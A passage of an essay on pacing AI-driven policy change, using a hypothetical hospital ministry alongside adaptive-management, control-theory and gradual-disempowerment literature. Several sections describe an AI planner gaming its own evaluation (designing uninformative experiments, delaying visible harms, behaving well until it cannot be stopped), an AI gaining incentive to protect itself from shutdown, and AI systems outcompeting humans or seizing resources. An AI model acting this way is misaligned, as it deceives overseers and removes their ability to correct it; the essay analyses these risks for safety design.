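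Since the rules stayed nearly the same, the programme could learn little about what stricter ones would do. This may have done little harm. In *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002) expected the passive approach to do nearly as well as the best active one. But duck harvests are a favourable case, because the existing rules were already tolerable, the first of Dror's conditions for muddling through.

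The lack of variation in hunting rules may matter more now. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that mallard numbers have fallen, although the total number of breeding ducks, 33.4 million, is close to the previous year's. According to Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, biologists blame drought and the loss of wetlands rather than hunting, and the Service will probably recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. The biologists may well be right, but this would be easier to show if the rules had been much stricter in some years.

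Disagreements among people have caused the programme more trouble than the biology of ducks has. In 2003 the regional councils that represent the states asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaskan mallards in this group, and subtracting them from the threshold gave 5.25 million. Simulations showed that the new threshold would make closed seasons 70 per cent more frequent, so the Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the policy's expected performance the same. The correction was reasonable, but it shows how much people can alter a policy by redefining what they measure. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, had warned that unresolved disputes over values were the greatest threat to the programme. Twenty years into the programme,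 Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, still thought managers needed to pay more attention to how society values waterfowl.

Yearly revision also takes a lot of paperwork. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to publish at least four documents for each hunting season, and from 2018 to 2025 the last one appeared an average of only seven days before hunting began. The Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces this with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the evidence requires one. The Service would still assess the ducks and decide on harvests every year. A health ministry could likewise review its hospitals every November without a new law each time.

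### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam holds back most of the sand that the Colorado River used to carry into the Grand Canyon. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary assessment by the US Geological Survey, reports that less than 5 per cent of the old supply remains. Without new sand, the canyon's sandbars wear away, and rafters lose their beaches.

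The US government has released artificial floods from a dam on the Colorado River since 1996 to lift sand from the riverbed onto the banks. The U.S. Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River* reports that these floods are about half as large as the spring floods before the dam was built, and much shorter. The government has to repeat them because normal flows erode the new sandbars.

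After the 1996 flood, the method worked as Holling and Walters intended. The flood helped to show that planners had overestimated how much sand was available. Further analysis found that sand from tributaries did not build up on the riverbed over several years when the dam released moderate or large amounts of water. Researchers therefore recommended holding floods soon after the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam, had delivered a lot of sand. A flood in 2004 tested this and enlarged the sandbars in the upper half of Marble Canyon, the first stretch below the Paria.

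From 2012, a formal protocol used measurements of sand to trigger floods. The results reported by Topping and colleagues depended on whether officials acted on the triggers:

| Period | Triggers | Floods | General result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5 | 4 | Floods added more sand to the bars than normal flows removed |
| 2017–2025 | 5 | 2 | Normal flows removed more sand than floods added |

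The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, lists four years since 2016 in its *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) in which officials held no flood despite a trigger, one more than the table implies. By either count, officials often skipped the experiment. Topping and colleagues conclude that skipping floods limited both learning and sandbar growth.

The two periods also differed in other ways, such as how much water the dam released between floods, so the comparison doesn't prove that more floods would have reversed the losses everywhere. Hazel, Kaplinski and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-decadal sandbar response to flow management downstream from a large dam*, found that at some sandbars floods can only replace the sand that normal dam operation erodes. Averages can also hide local losses. At twelve long-term sites in Marble Canyon, the average amount of high sand fell only slightly between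 1990 and 2025, but half the sites were in long-term decline while most of the others grew. Similarly, a hospital board that looked only at national stroke deaths would miss what was happening in the mountain districts.

Cost doesn't fully explain why officials skip floods. In May 2026 the Bureau presented a proposal for a twelve-hour flood that would cost between $189,000 and $1.1 million. Its planning team was divided, partly because forecasts of the river's flow were low. Most of the team supported a separate plan to release cold water against smallmouth bass, an invasive fish, which would cost about $24–25 million. Similar releases had cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, and surveys found no young bass in either year. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided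 against releases for the canyon's ecology and recreation even though conditions had met the scientific thresholds.

If officials are free to ignore a trigger for experiments, they will probably run the fewest when money or water is short. A health ministry that wants to learn from trials of AI plans would do better to require the trials in advance and publish a reason whenever it skips one.

### Limits on yearly changes in fishing quotas

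The closest ecological parallel to a rate cap is a limit on how much a fishing quota may change each year. The European Union's 2004 recovery plan for cod, for example, generally limited changes to 15 per cent. Without such a limit, the quota may jump whenever scientists revise their estimate of the stock, and fishing companies can't plan. The limit also reduces the effect of survey errors. If a survey overestimates an unchanged stock by 30 per cent, a quota that follows the survey rises by 30 per cent, but under a 10 per cent limit it rises by only 10 per cent.

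The difficulty comes when the stock really has declined. Suppose a stock of 100 units grows by 20 a year and people catch 20. Then growth falls to 10. Managers notice at once, but a rule limits how fast they may cut the quota. Suppose too that the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 80. If growth stays at 10 and nothing else changes, the results are:

| Largest cut per year | Years of overfishing | Final stock, starting at 100 | Final stock, starting at 85 |
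|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 76 | 61 |
| 20% | 3 | 91 | 76 |
| 40% | 1 | 98 | 83 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 85 |

A limit of 20 per cent is safe for the larger stock but leads to collapse if the stock is already depleted. In reality a shrinking stock often grows less each year, so the losses would be worse than these.

More detailed simulations give similar results. *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks* tested limits on quota changes for fish such as cod and haddock, using simulations in which scientists had imperfect data. It measured the total catch and the risk that the breeding stock would fall below a danger level. Limits did less harm when stocks were plentiful. When a stock was small or shrinking, managers needed to change catches faster. In similar simulations of flatfish, limits of 20 to 40 per cent made little difference to catches or their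 stability, but a limit of 10 per cent could affect managers' ability to meet their targets. *Management strategy evaluation of New Zealand ling stocks* (Mormede, 2024) found that the limit on quota changes had little influence on three stocks of ling, a deep-water fish. All three were above their target size, so this is evidence that limits do little harm when stocks are plentiful.

Managers often act too slowly even without a formal limit. In 1989, scientists advised Canada to set its northern cod quota at 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000, and in 1992 it had to close the fishery. Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, found that delay reduces catches, lengthens recovery and makes collapse more likely. They attribute the delay to politics, since cutting a quota costs money now. A legal limit on quota cuts would give a reluctant minister another reason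 to wait.

A safer rule would let quotas rise slowly but fall quickly, or suspend the limit when a stock is in danger. The hospital law could similarly cap new changes but let the board reverse recent ones as fast as is safe. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a reversal, because a ministry trying to avoid the cap could describe a new reform as a return to an older arrangement.

Agencies can also treat stable regulations as a goal instead of a requirement. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2022) adopted a strategy for eastern mallards that aims for few changes in regulations from year to year, a large harvest, and few closed seasons. An agency can relax a goal like this when the duck population is at risk. But because the goal can be relaxed, it offers less protection against someone who makes a good case for rapid change.

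### How often people carry it out

Adaptive management has proved hard to put into practice. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 river and coastal planning exercises he had taken part in. Only seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Ten years later he reviewed more than a hundred attempts and found that most had never produced an experimental programme. The experiments that did go ahead had serious monitoring problems.

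Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer searched the scientific literature in 2013 and found 1,336 articles about adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. The true number of projects is probably higher because agencies don't always publish what they do, but nobody can judge the results of a project without a public record.

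Success is also hard to establish. *Adaptive management*, a review of how researchers use the term, found that more than half of the studies that reported using the method claimed it had succeeded, but none measured its benefits or costs against an alternative. The duck programme has lasted, but this literature can't show how much better the ducks or the hunters have done than they would have under ordinary yearly rules.

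Walters attributed most failures to the institutions involved. Large experiments need far more monitoring than agencies usually pay for. Decision-makers don't like to admit uncertainty, and few people are willing to do years of organising. His 1997 article also described experiments that managers considered too expensive or too risky for the ecosystem, and opposition from officials with interests to protect. Slow results make these problems worse, because a minister who approves the salmon experiment would be blamed for four years of smaller catches, while a successor might get the credit.

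AI could remove some of these obstacles. It can process monitoring data cheaply, build several rival models in a day and do much of the organising. It would help less where a minister doesn't want to admit uncertainty. If the AI's forecasts looked precise enough, the minister might even feel less need for an experiment.

### When steady results hide a growing danger

In 1996, Holling and Gary Meffe argued that successful control can make an ecosystem more fragile. Managers suppress some natural variation, such as fires, floods or pest outbreaks. The results are good at first, so people build homes and businesses that depend on continued control. The agency concentrates on controlling the system more cheaply and pays less attention to how it is changing. When control fails, the damage is much greater than it would have been before.

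In forests, for example, thick bark protects large conifers from ordinary fires, according to IIASA's 1979 report. But after decades of fire prevention, brush and smaller trees build up between them, and the next fire can burn hot enough to kill the conifers over large areas. Spraying against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that damages Canadian forests, saved many jobs but left the forest more vulnerable to later outbreaks. IIASA's *Adaptive Environmental Management* quotes a warning from Holling's 1978 book that people and institutions in such a system "can 'forget' the existence of limits until it is too late".

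In 2015, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues modeled a polluted lake, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland. In all three models, reducing variation over periods of two to four years could increase the risk of crossing a threshold into a worse state. Managers who smooth out fluctuations also lose information, including signs that a system is becoming less able to recover. Because these results come from models, they show that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

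An AI system that manages hospitals could hide a problem in a similar way. Suppose it keeps waiting times at four weeks by moving patients to wherever there is room. Over several years, spare capacity falls from 4,000 beds to 400, but published waiting times stay the same. The board approves each year's plan because nothing seems wrong, and then a severe flu season fills the last beds within days. If the AI had moved fewer patients, waiting times would have risen in a few places each winter, giving the board a reason to investigate.

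This is a stronger argument against judging AI plans by whether a few published figures stay level than against a rate cap. A cap limits how fast people change policy and doesn't necessarily make the results steadier. The November review should also measure reserves, such as spare beds, trained staff and the time the service could run without its AI.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

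Hospitals offer faster feedback than most ecosystems. A ministry can count stroke deaths every week, while the salmon managers wait four years. But the duck programme could accumulate evidence over many years because it was always studying the same kind of bird. If judging an AI planner took six years, and the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, that length would double twenty times before the evaluation ended. What the auditors learned about stroke care in the first year would probably still be useful in the sixth, even if their findings about the planner were out of date.

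Comparison cases are also easier to find for some parts of the proposal than for others. There is only one Grand Canyon, but there are 200 hospitals, so the ministry could choose by lottery which districts try a plan first. The comparison would fail if the other districts didn't stay different, for example because one company supplied every hospital with the same AI and updated it everywhere on the same night. Some effects of AI, such as a change in what voters believe or in the number of jobs nationally, reach every district at once. Countries could compare themselves with one another, but they differ in so many ways that the evidence would be much weaker.

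Both ecosystems and societies may have thresholds that people discover only by crossing them. In the Great Lakes, a parasitic fish called the sea lamprey kills lake trout. Lampreys still find trout when they become scarce, and the trout population can suddenly crash. Catches are highest near the point of collapse, so Walters described a "surfing policy" in which managers let fishing increase until a collapse begins and then cut it quickly. In his account, monitoring could detect a collapse in time, but political debate about cutting catches could take years.

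A surfing policy is defensible only if the system can recover. Trout can come back after a crash if people stop fishing in time, and a country might recover from a badly planned hospital reform. But if the threshold is the point at which people can no longer switch off or replace an AI system, crossing it leaves no recovery period to learn from. The ecological record supports staying well away from such a threshold but offers little help in finding it.

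The largest difference is that the managed animals don't write the plan or anticipate its review. Ducks don't know when they will be counted, and they don't benefit from looking more numerous than they are. The people in these systems do behave strategically. Fishing crews under-report catches, power companies argue against floods, and state councils ask for changes to the rules on closed seasons. Walters included harvesters and officials in his idea of the system for this reason.

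An AI planner with aims of its own could affect the evidence by proposing only experiments that reveal nothing about its conduct, leaving the correct explanation out of the set of models, or choosing changes whose harms appear after November. If it can make the results look exactly as they would under a planner with good aims, both explanations have the same likelihood and the weights never change.

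The board could restore some of the difference by not letting the planner design the experiment. Independent scientists could write down the rival explanations, a lottery could pick the districts after the planner finished its draft, and auditors could choose what to measure without telling the planner. These steps would help with the stroke plan, because the planner can't easily control who lives or dies, but they would help much less with a planner that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

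## Whether capped steps keep a changing society on course

A November review can find an error, but the ministry still has to repair it faster than it grows. Suppose that 4,000 beds are in the wrong places. If nobody acts, the error grows by a fifth each year, because staff move away from the old wards and other plans build on the new arrangement. The ministry can put right at most 1,000 beds a year. Let $x$ be the error in thousands of beds, $a$ the factor by which it grows without repair, and $r$ the most the ministry can repair in one planning cycle. Next year's error is

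$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - r,$$

so the error shrinks only if

$$x < \frac{r}{a-1}.$$

With $a = 1.2$ and $r = 1$, the limit is 5. An error of 4 falls to 3.8 after a year and disappears in the ninth year. An error of 6 rises to 6.2 after a year and passes 10 in the ninth, although the ministry repairs the same number of beds every year in both cases.

Discovering an error late lowers the limit, because the error keeps growing in the meantime. A one-year delay reduces the limit from 5 to about 4.17. A shortage of surgeons takes eight years to appear, and a delay that long would reduce the limit to 1.16.

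Stein (2003), a control engineer, explains that if a system moves away from its target without control, and its controls have limited range or speed, some disturbances will always be too large for them. In simulations, the X-29, an experimental American jet, handled small commands well, but slightly larger ones made its control surfaces move at their top speed, and it went out of control. Media reports blamed a similar limit for the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype in 1989.

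Stein's rule of thumb is that an aircraft's controls should work at least ten times as fast as the aircraft departs from its course. The X-29's controls were less than seven times as fast, and it flew only because officials relaxed the usual safety requirements. Ministries differ from aircraft, but by the same rough arithmetic, a ministry would need four or five reviews a year to control an error that grows by 20 per cent annually.

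### Capping advance but not retreat

New plans bring new errors. If each year's plans add an error of $e$, the limit becomes $(r-e)/(a-1)$. A cap that slows new plans reduces $e$ and raises the limit, but a cap that also slows repair reduces $r$ and can lower it:

| | New error each year | Most repair each year | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cap halves new plans only | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
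| Cap halves new plans and repairs | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If every error came from the ministry's own plans, halving both its advances and its retreats would do no harm, because the errors to be corrected would also be half as large. But some errors come from elsewhere, such as a wave of fraud using new AI tools, and a cap on the ministry doesn't shrink those. The case for capping advance but not retreat is therefore much the same for hospitals as for fishing quotas.

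Unlimited repair can also make errors larger if the ministry works from old figures. Suppose its figures are a year old, and it repairs 1.2 times the error they show. This would remove the whole error if the figures were current. Instead, an error of 1 becomes an error of 1.67 in the opposite direction after four years and 2.26 in the original direction after seven. If the ministry repairs only half the error shown, the swings die away. The right size for a repair depends on how recent the evidence is, and a fixed cap doesn't adjust for this.

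A penalty on change is more flexible than a cap. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a government that adjusts restrictions during an epidemic in a country of 60 million. Errors in an epidemic grow by themselves, since a few infections multiply if everything stays open. The simulation penalizes each change in restrictions by the square of its size. Without this penalty, the best policy would swing between the strictest and loosest rules, and people would stop complying. The government can still make a very large change if enough lives depend on it. But a minister who wants to move fast could easily argue that a change justifies its penalty, so a penalty gives less protection than a cap.

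### Investments that a short plan never makes

Suppose a ministry is considering a flood wall for a riverside hospital. The wall would cost 10 and save 3 a year, starting the year after the ministry builds it. It would save 6 within a three-year plan and 9 within a four-year plan, so the ministry would reject it under either. Within a five-year plan it would save 12, so the ministry would build it.

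A ministry that makes a new three-year plan every year will never build the wall, because the calculation is the same each time. Over twenty years this leaves it 47 worse off, since the wall would have saved 57 and cost 10. Every review will find that the plan met its forecast, because the forecast included the floods.

Engineers call this way of planning model predictive control. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. In Melhani and colleagues' simulation, planning 35 days ahead and replanning every day gave the lowest actual cost. Formally, the planner minimises

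$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + F(x_N),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of taking action $u_k$ in state $x_k$, $N$ is the number of steps it looks ahead, and $F$ is an optional charge that depends on the state in which the plan leaves things. Without $F$, nothing after step $N$ counts.

Planning further ahead doesn't always solve the problem. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, discuss a planner that can wait forever however far ahead it looks. With the numbers in their example, a ministry could keep an old records system for 1 a year or spend 1 to switch to a new one. The new system would then cost 0 and 1.5 in alternate years, an average of 0.75. Over three years, switching now costs $1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5$, while waiting a year costs $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$. So the ministry plans to switch next year,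 and a year later it makes the same plan again. The same happens with any odd number of years, even 1,001, because waiting always lets the plan end just before an expensive year.

To remedy this, Schwenkel and colleagues give later years steadily less weight. In a three-year plan with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, switching now costs 1.5 and waiting costs 1.67, so the ministry switches. They prove that, under standard assumptions, this method comes as close as desired to the best long-run average if the planner looks far enough ahead. But the declining weights also make the flood wall harder to justify, since the planner would build it only with a plan of eight years or more.

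### What a plan leaves behind

As a plan nears its end, the planner has less and less reason to look after anything that will outlast the plan. It can save money in the last months by skipping maintenance or using up supplies. If it replans every month and always looks a year ahead, it never reaches those last months. But in the hospital scheme the agents carry out the whole year's plan before the next one begins, so the neglect would happen every winter.

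The ministry could therefore make the planning horizon longer than the planning cycle, for instance by planning five years ahead and carrying out only the first year before planning again. But an AI system with a longer horizon has more reason to protect itself from interruption. With a horizon of five years instead of one, self-protection would become worthwhile at about a fifth of the shutdown risk.

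A condition on the end state would let the AI keep its short horizon. If the ministry credited a three-year plan with more than 4 for leaving a wall behind, the AI would choose to build the wall. The wall earns that much in two more years, so the credit is easy to justify. The ministry could also require every plan to end with a minimum number of spare beds and trained staff. The overseer's approval in MONA serves a similar purpose.

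These end conditions account for the long-term effects that a short plan leaves out, so designers have to get them right. Schwenkel and colleagues note that designers usually need to know the best way to run the system before they can write the conditions, and must redo the work whenever costs change. Alamir and Pannocchia (2020), in *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint*, report that engineers generally think a planner can't have both a short horizon and no end condition. Their method has both, but the horizon must still be long enough for the system to reach the desired state. One controller in *Oracle-based economic predictive control* (2021) relies on its end condition for stability, though a long enough horizon can nearly replace that condition.

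Melhani and colleagues used no end condition because a suitable one is usually too hard to derive for an epidemic. Their model has only nine variables, and nobody could derive an end condition for a whole society, which has far more. But a ministry can set a minimum number of spare hospital beds without knowing what the ideal health service looks like.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that each visible crisis also takes money and experts away from prevention, until an institution no longer has anyone who can plan far ahead. Sahoo proposes separate prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. The argument rests mainly on Sahoo's own simulation, so it is weak evidence about how fast this would happen. But a protected budget is a sensible way to pay for the flood wall, provided someone outside the annual cycle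 decides what to build.

### Small decisions that nobody adds up

Even if a ministry repairs its errors and builds its flood walls, its steps may still lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen. The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York, the only service that ran in any weather. Travellers usually preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Each decided only how to make the next trip, and the railway eventually lost so much money that it stopped carrying passengers.

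Suppose that 1,000 residents would each pay 20 a year to know that a train will run in a snowstorm, and that the railway loses 15,000 a year. That assurance is worth 20,000 a year to them, so the town should keep the railway. But ticket sales don't measure this value. Something similar could happen to local doctors if people used AI for ordinary complaints and wanted a doctor only in an emergency. The practice could close even if each patient chose well every time.

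Drift is also hard to see if people compare each year only with the last. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He thought each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. If a health service loses 2 per cent of its experienced staff each year, people reviewing it annually will hardly notice. A board member who serves six years will see a loss of 11 per cent. After thirty years the service will have lost 45 per cent, and if every member serves six years, none will have seen more than about a quarter of that loss.

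### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that AI could cause this kind of drift. It argues that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI system seeks power and no model is a sudden leap beyond the last. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they cannot work without people, and that AI could remove that dependence one useful step at a time.

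About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers, who spend their wages on things people want. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one where AI makes decisions faster. Once firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. People might become richer but have less influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

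*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply that its author calls "very rough", objects that people will still own the capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to owners, and if it does, governments can tax it. A few people would likely become extremely powerful, which is bad but different from everyone losing control. This seems a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is less reassuring for people without shares, and wealth doesn't always preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, even though it started with most of the advantages.

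Harmful ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail. AI can write, recommend and consume culture, which would weaken that limit. It could also produce persuasive new ideas faster than people learn to resist them. According to the reply, this does remove an old protection, but people with money will still choose what they read and watch, and others will copy those who are visibly doing well. That may work against harms that show quickly, such as those from an addictive app, but it would work less well against harms that take a generation to appear.

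States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the police. The reply accepts this argument for ordinary citizens but not for presidents and the heads of AI companies, because an honest AI would warn them that they were losing control and they are few enough to agree on a response. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is competent and shares their aims.

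Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy state to correct an unhealthy economy can shift the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone out of taxes on AI, people keep an income but depend on a state that no longer depends on their work. Giving everyone an AI that faithfully serves them has a similar problem. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* notes that Kulveit and colleagues do not think this would be enough. Three regions with perfectly loyal AI advisers could still vote in ways that cut each region's funding from 10 units to 9.

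A cap on beds would not stop any of this, because a ministry could hand one more kind of decision to AI each year without moving any beds. Each handover might pass its review because the AI did make better decisions.

### Whether people would notice and resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can deal with these problems as they appear, because gradual change gives them time to understand what is happening and they will have powerful AI to help. The reply estimates that, if the AI is well aligned, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The case for capped steps depends on a similar hope that people can recognize and correct problems as they arise.

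Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Countries also have different institutions, so AI is unlikely to spread through all of them in the same way. Jedlička expects sharp conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they expect it to do.

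Resistance probably makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. So resistance is likely to be most effective early, when the losses still look small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

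People may also become worse at noticing the drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. Following good advice is harmless in itself, but the danger comes when people end up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. The study adds that teams of people and AI could spread such judgements if they outcompete people working alone. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks whether a society that already has trouble telling what is true would recognise the drift.

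In the hospital example, disempowerment reduces $r$, the ministry's capacity for repair. Suppose $r$ starts at 1 and falls by 5 per cent a year as experienced staff leave. An error of 4.5, which the ministry could have removed at its original capacity, shrinks to 4.29 over three years and then grows. After nine years it is above 5. The board would receive three encouraging reports in a row before the trend turned, and by then the ministry would have lost 14 per cent of its capacity for repair.

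People can therefore respond to problems as they appear only while they keep the means to do so. A ministry could measure this directly, for example by timing how quickly its staff can reverse a change without help from AI. That would be a better early warning than the size of the error.

### Whether slow progress ends as badly as fast

Some writers think the pace of change hardly matters to the outcome. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that slow development "would very likely be catastrophic". AI would keep improving, people couldn't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up, and more and more power would go to AI. Once some group of AI systems was able to take the planet's resources, the future would depend on whether any of them cared deeply about people. Yudkowsky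 and Soares say they are predicting the outcome and don't claim to know the route or the date.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a similar conclusion from much more hopeful assumptions. It assumes that early superintelligent AI is fairly kind, experiments give useful warnings, and defensive systems stop any AI that tries to seize control. But nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, and no single authority is in charge. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and some try to acquire as much as they can. Those systems gain more resources and make more copies, so over many generations they outcompete the kinder ones. The essay offers a very uncertain guess that most people would die within 10 to 80 years.

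Suppose an expansionist group of AI systems starts with a millionth of the resources that the others have, and its resources double relative to theirs every year. It would catch up in about 20 years, or in about 145 if a cap held its relative growth to 10 per cent a year. The cap postpones the outcome but doesn't prevent it, so the argument about endpoints is right, though incomplete.

The extra time could still be very valuable. Suppose researchers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding safeguards that would last. Their chance of success would be 18 per cent over twenty years and 77 per cent over 145 years. Slow progress would end as badly as fast only if the extra years added almost nothing. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* doesn't claim that they add so little. It mainly concludes that people must solve the hard parts of alignment early, which is a reason to want more time before the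 change begins.

The calculation assumes that a cap slows AI without slowing the search for safeguards. If researchers need more capable AI to find those safeguards, the cap would delay both. If the cap applied only to hospitals, AI would keep improving while the hospitals changed slowly, and the safeguards would have to work on more powerful systems every year.

A commenter on the essay defends muddling through on different grounds, arguing that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 couldn't have planned for aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet, and that a detailed plan for a good future would probably have made things worse. The commenter adds that a central authority strong enough to prevent every bad outcome would be dangerous too, but doesn't claim that muddling through is likely to work. This is a fair reason to avoid a detailed plan for the next century, but not to go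 fast. An older essay, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, finds that slow progress seems more likely to turn out well overall, though it isn't safer in every respect. Favoring slow progress is probably more defensible while nobody knows how hard the safeguards are to find.

### Fixed reference points

The simplest remedy for a shifting baseline is to use a fixed one. Climate agreements measure warming from the late nineteenth century, so a year that is only slightly hotter than the last still counts as part of a large change. A health ministry could publish every result alongside the figures for last year and for 2026. The 2 per cent annual loss of staff would then appear as an 18 per cent loss after ten years.

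People can use a fixed baseline to measure how far society has changed, but not to judge whether it should have. Hospitals have changed greatly since 1926, for example, and few people would want the old ones back. People's values will also change, partly because of AI, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external reference point. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, among other things. Such figures can rise for good reasons, so a ministry would need to judge them against something more basic, such as whether people could still take back a decision they had handed over.

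### Cumulative limits

A cumulative limit caps the total change, in addition to the cap on each cycle. The hospital law might allow a change of 2,000 beds a year but no more than 6,000 in total from the 2026 arrangement without a special vote. At full speed, the ministry would reach that limit in three years, and the country would then have to decide whether to go further in that direction. British climate law has used a similar method since 2008. It limits total emissions over five-year periods, so high emissions in one year leave less for the others.

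The limit has to be measured from a fixed starting point. A limit of 6,000 beds in any ten-year period would only be a lower cap on the rate of change, because the ministry could keep moving 600 beds a year and replace the whole service in 67 years.

The law also has to define what the limit counts. If the ministry closes 2,000 beds and later reopens them, it has moved 4,000 beds but ended up where it started. A limit on total movement would count the reopenings against the ministry's allowance, which would discourage it from correcting mistakes. A limit on distance from the starting point would leave it free to reverse course, which fits the case for capping advance but not retreat. The ministry could still close and reopen beds repeatedly, but the annual cap would slow each cycle.

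Drift can also occur in whatever the limit doesn't measure. If the law limits only changes in the number of hospital beds, the ministry can still change who decides which patients get them. Adding more measures helps, but fifty limits could still allow a large change if every measure moved most of the way to its limit at once. If a cumulative limit holds for years while demand for change grows, the result could be a sudden jump, so a good reform must be able to win the special vote.

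### Long-range reviews

Every five or ten years, people could review the whole direction of change, as in Etzioni's mixed scanning. In the same review, they could approve the flood wall and set the end-state conditions for the next few annual plans. This would leave long-range judgement to people while the AI systems kept planning one year at a time.

Such reviews are useful only for errors that grow slowly. With $r = 1$, an error that grows by 2 per cent a year can be repaired up to a size of 50, and a ten-year delay lowers this limit to 41. For an error that grows by 20 per cent a year, the same delay lowers the limit from 5 to 0.8. So a ministry can leave the gradual loss of skills to a ten-year review, but not fraud that spreads with each new AI model.

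People may also treat a rare review as a formality. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise it. Voters said no in 1977, 1997 and 2017, which left the constitution as it was. They may have been satisfied with it or distrusted whoever would run the convention.

Drift depends more on the default than on how often people vote. If AI takes over more decisions each year unless voters object, the drift continues when the public isn't paying attention. A cumulative limit that only voters can raise would stop it even then, but would also stop useful reforms. The longer those reforms are on hold, the more the people drafting the next proposal can ask for, so the ministry would need to let voters approve a small extension without accepting a large one.

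## Enforcing a limit on pace between rival companies and states

A law on hospital beds binds one ministry, and its cap does not require the companies whose AI drafts the ministry's plans to slow down. Those companies compete with one another, and most come from two rival countries. To limit them all, governments would have to agree on what to count, check each other's figures and make cheating unattractive.

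### What to count

| Quantity | How easily inspectors can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Fairly easily, since few factories make the best chips | Better software, and what people use the chips for |
| Robots | Fairly easily, once someone has defined a robot | Changes that need only software |
| AI capability | With difficulty, since scores depend on the choice of tasks | How many people use a system, and for what |
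| Deployment | With great difficulty, since most use is private | Little, if anyone could count it |
| Economic growth | Easily, but only afterwards | Changes in who makes decisions |

The easiest quantities to check, such as chips, robots and economic growth, are poor measures of social change. A ministry might need only a few extra chips and no robots to let AI decide which towns keep a stroke ward, and the economy would hardly grow. If free AI consultations replaced paid ones, measured output might even fall while patients' lives changed a great deal. Deployment comes closest to measuring social change because it covers what AI does, such as how many ambulance calls it assigns, but a regulator would have to look inside every firm and home to count it.

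A cap on computing power also weakens as software improves. If the law lets computing power double each year and better software triples what each chip can do in that time, AI can do six times as much work.

The best approach may be for rival countries to cap computing power, which each can check on the other's territory, and for each government to cap AI deployment at home, starting with its own ministries. The international cap would slow the AI development that creates pressure for change, while the domestic caps would slow the change itself.

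### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

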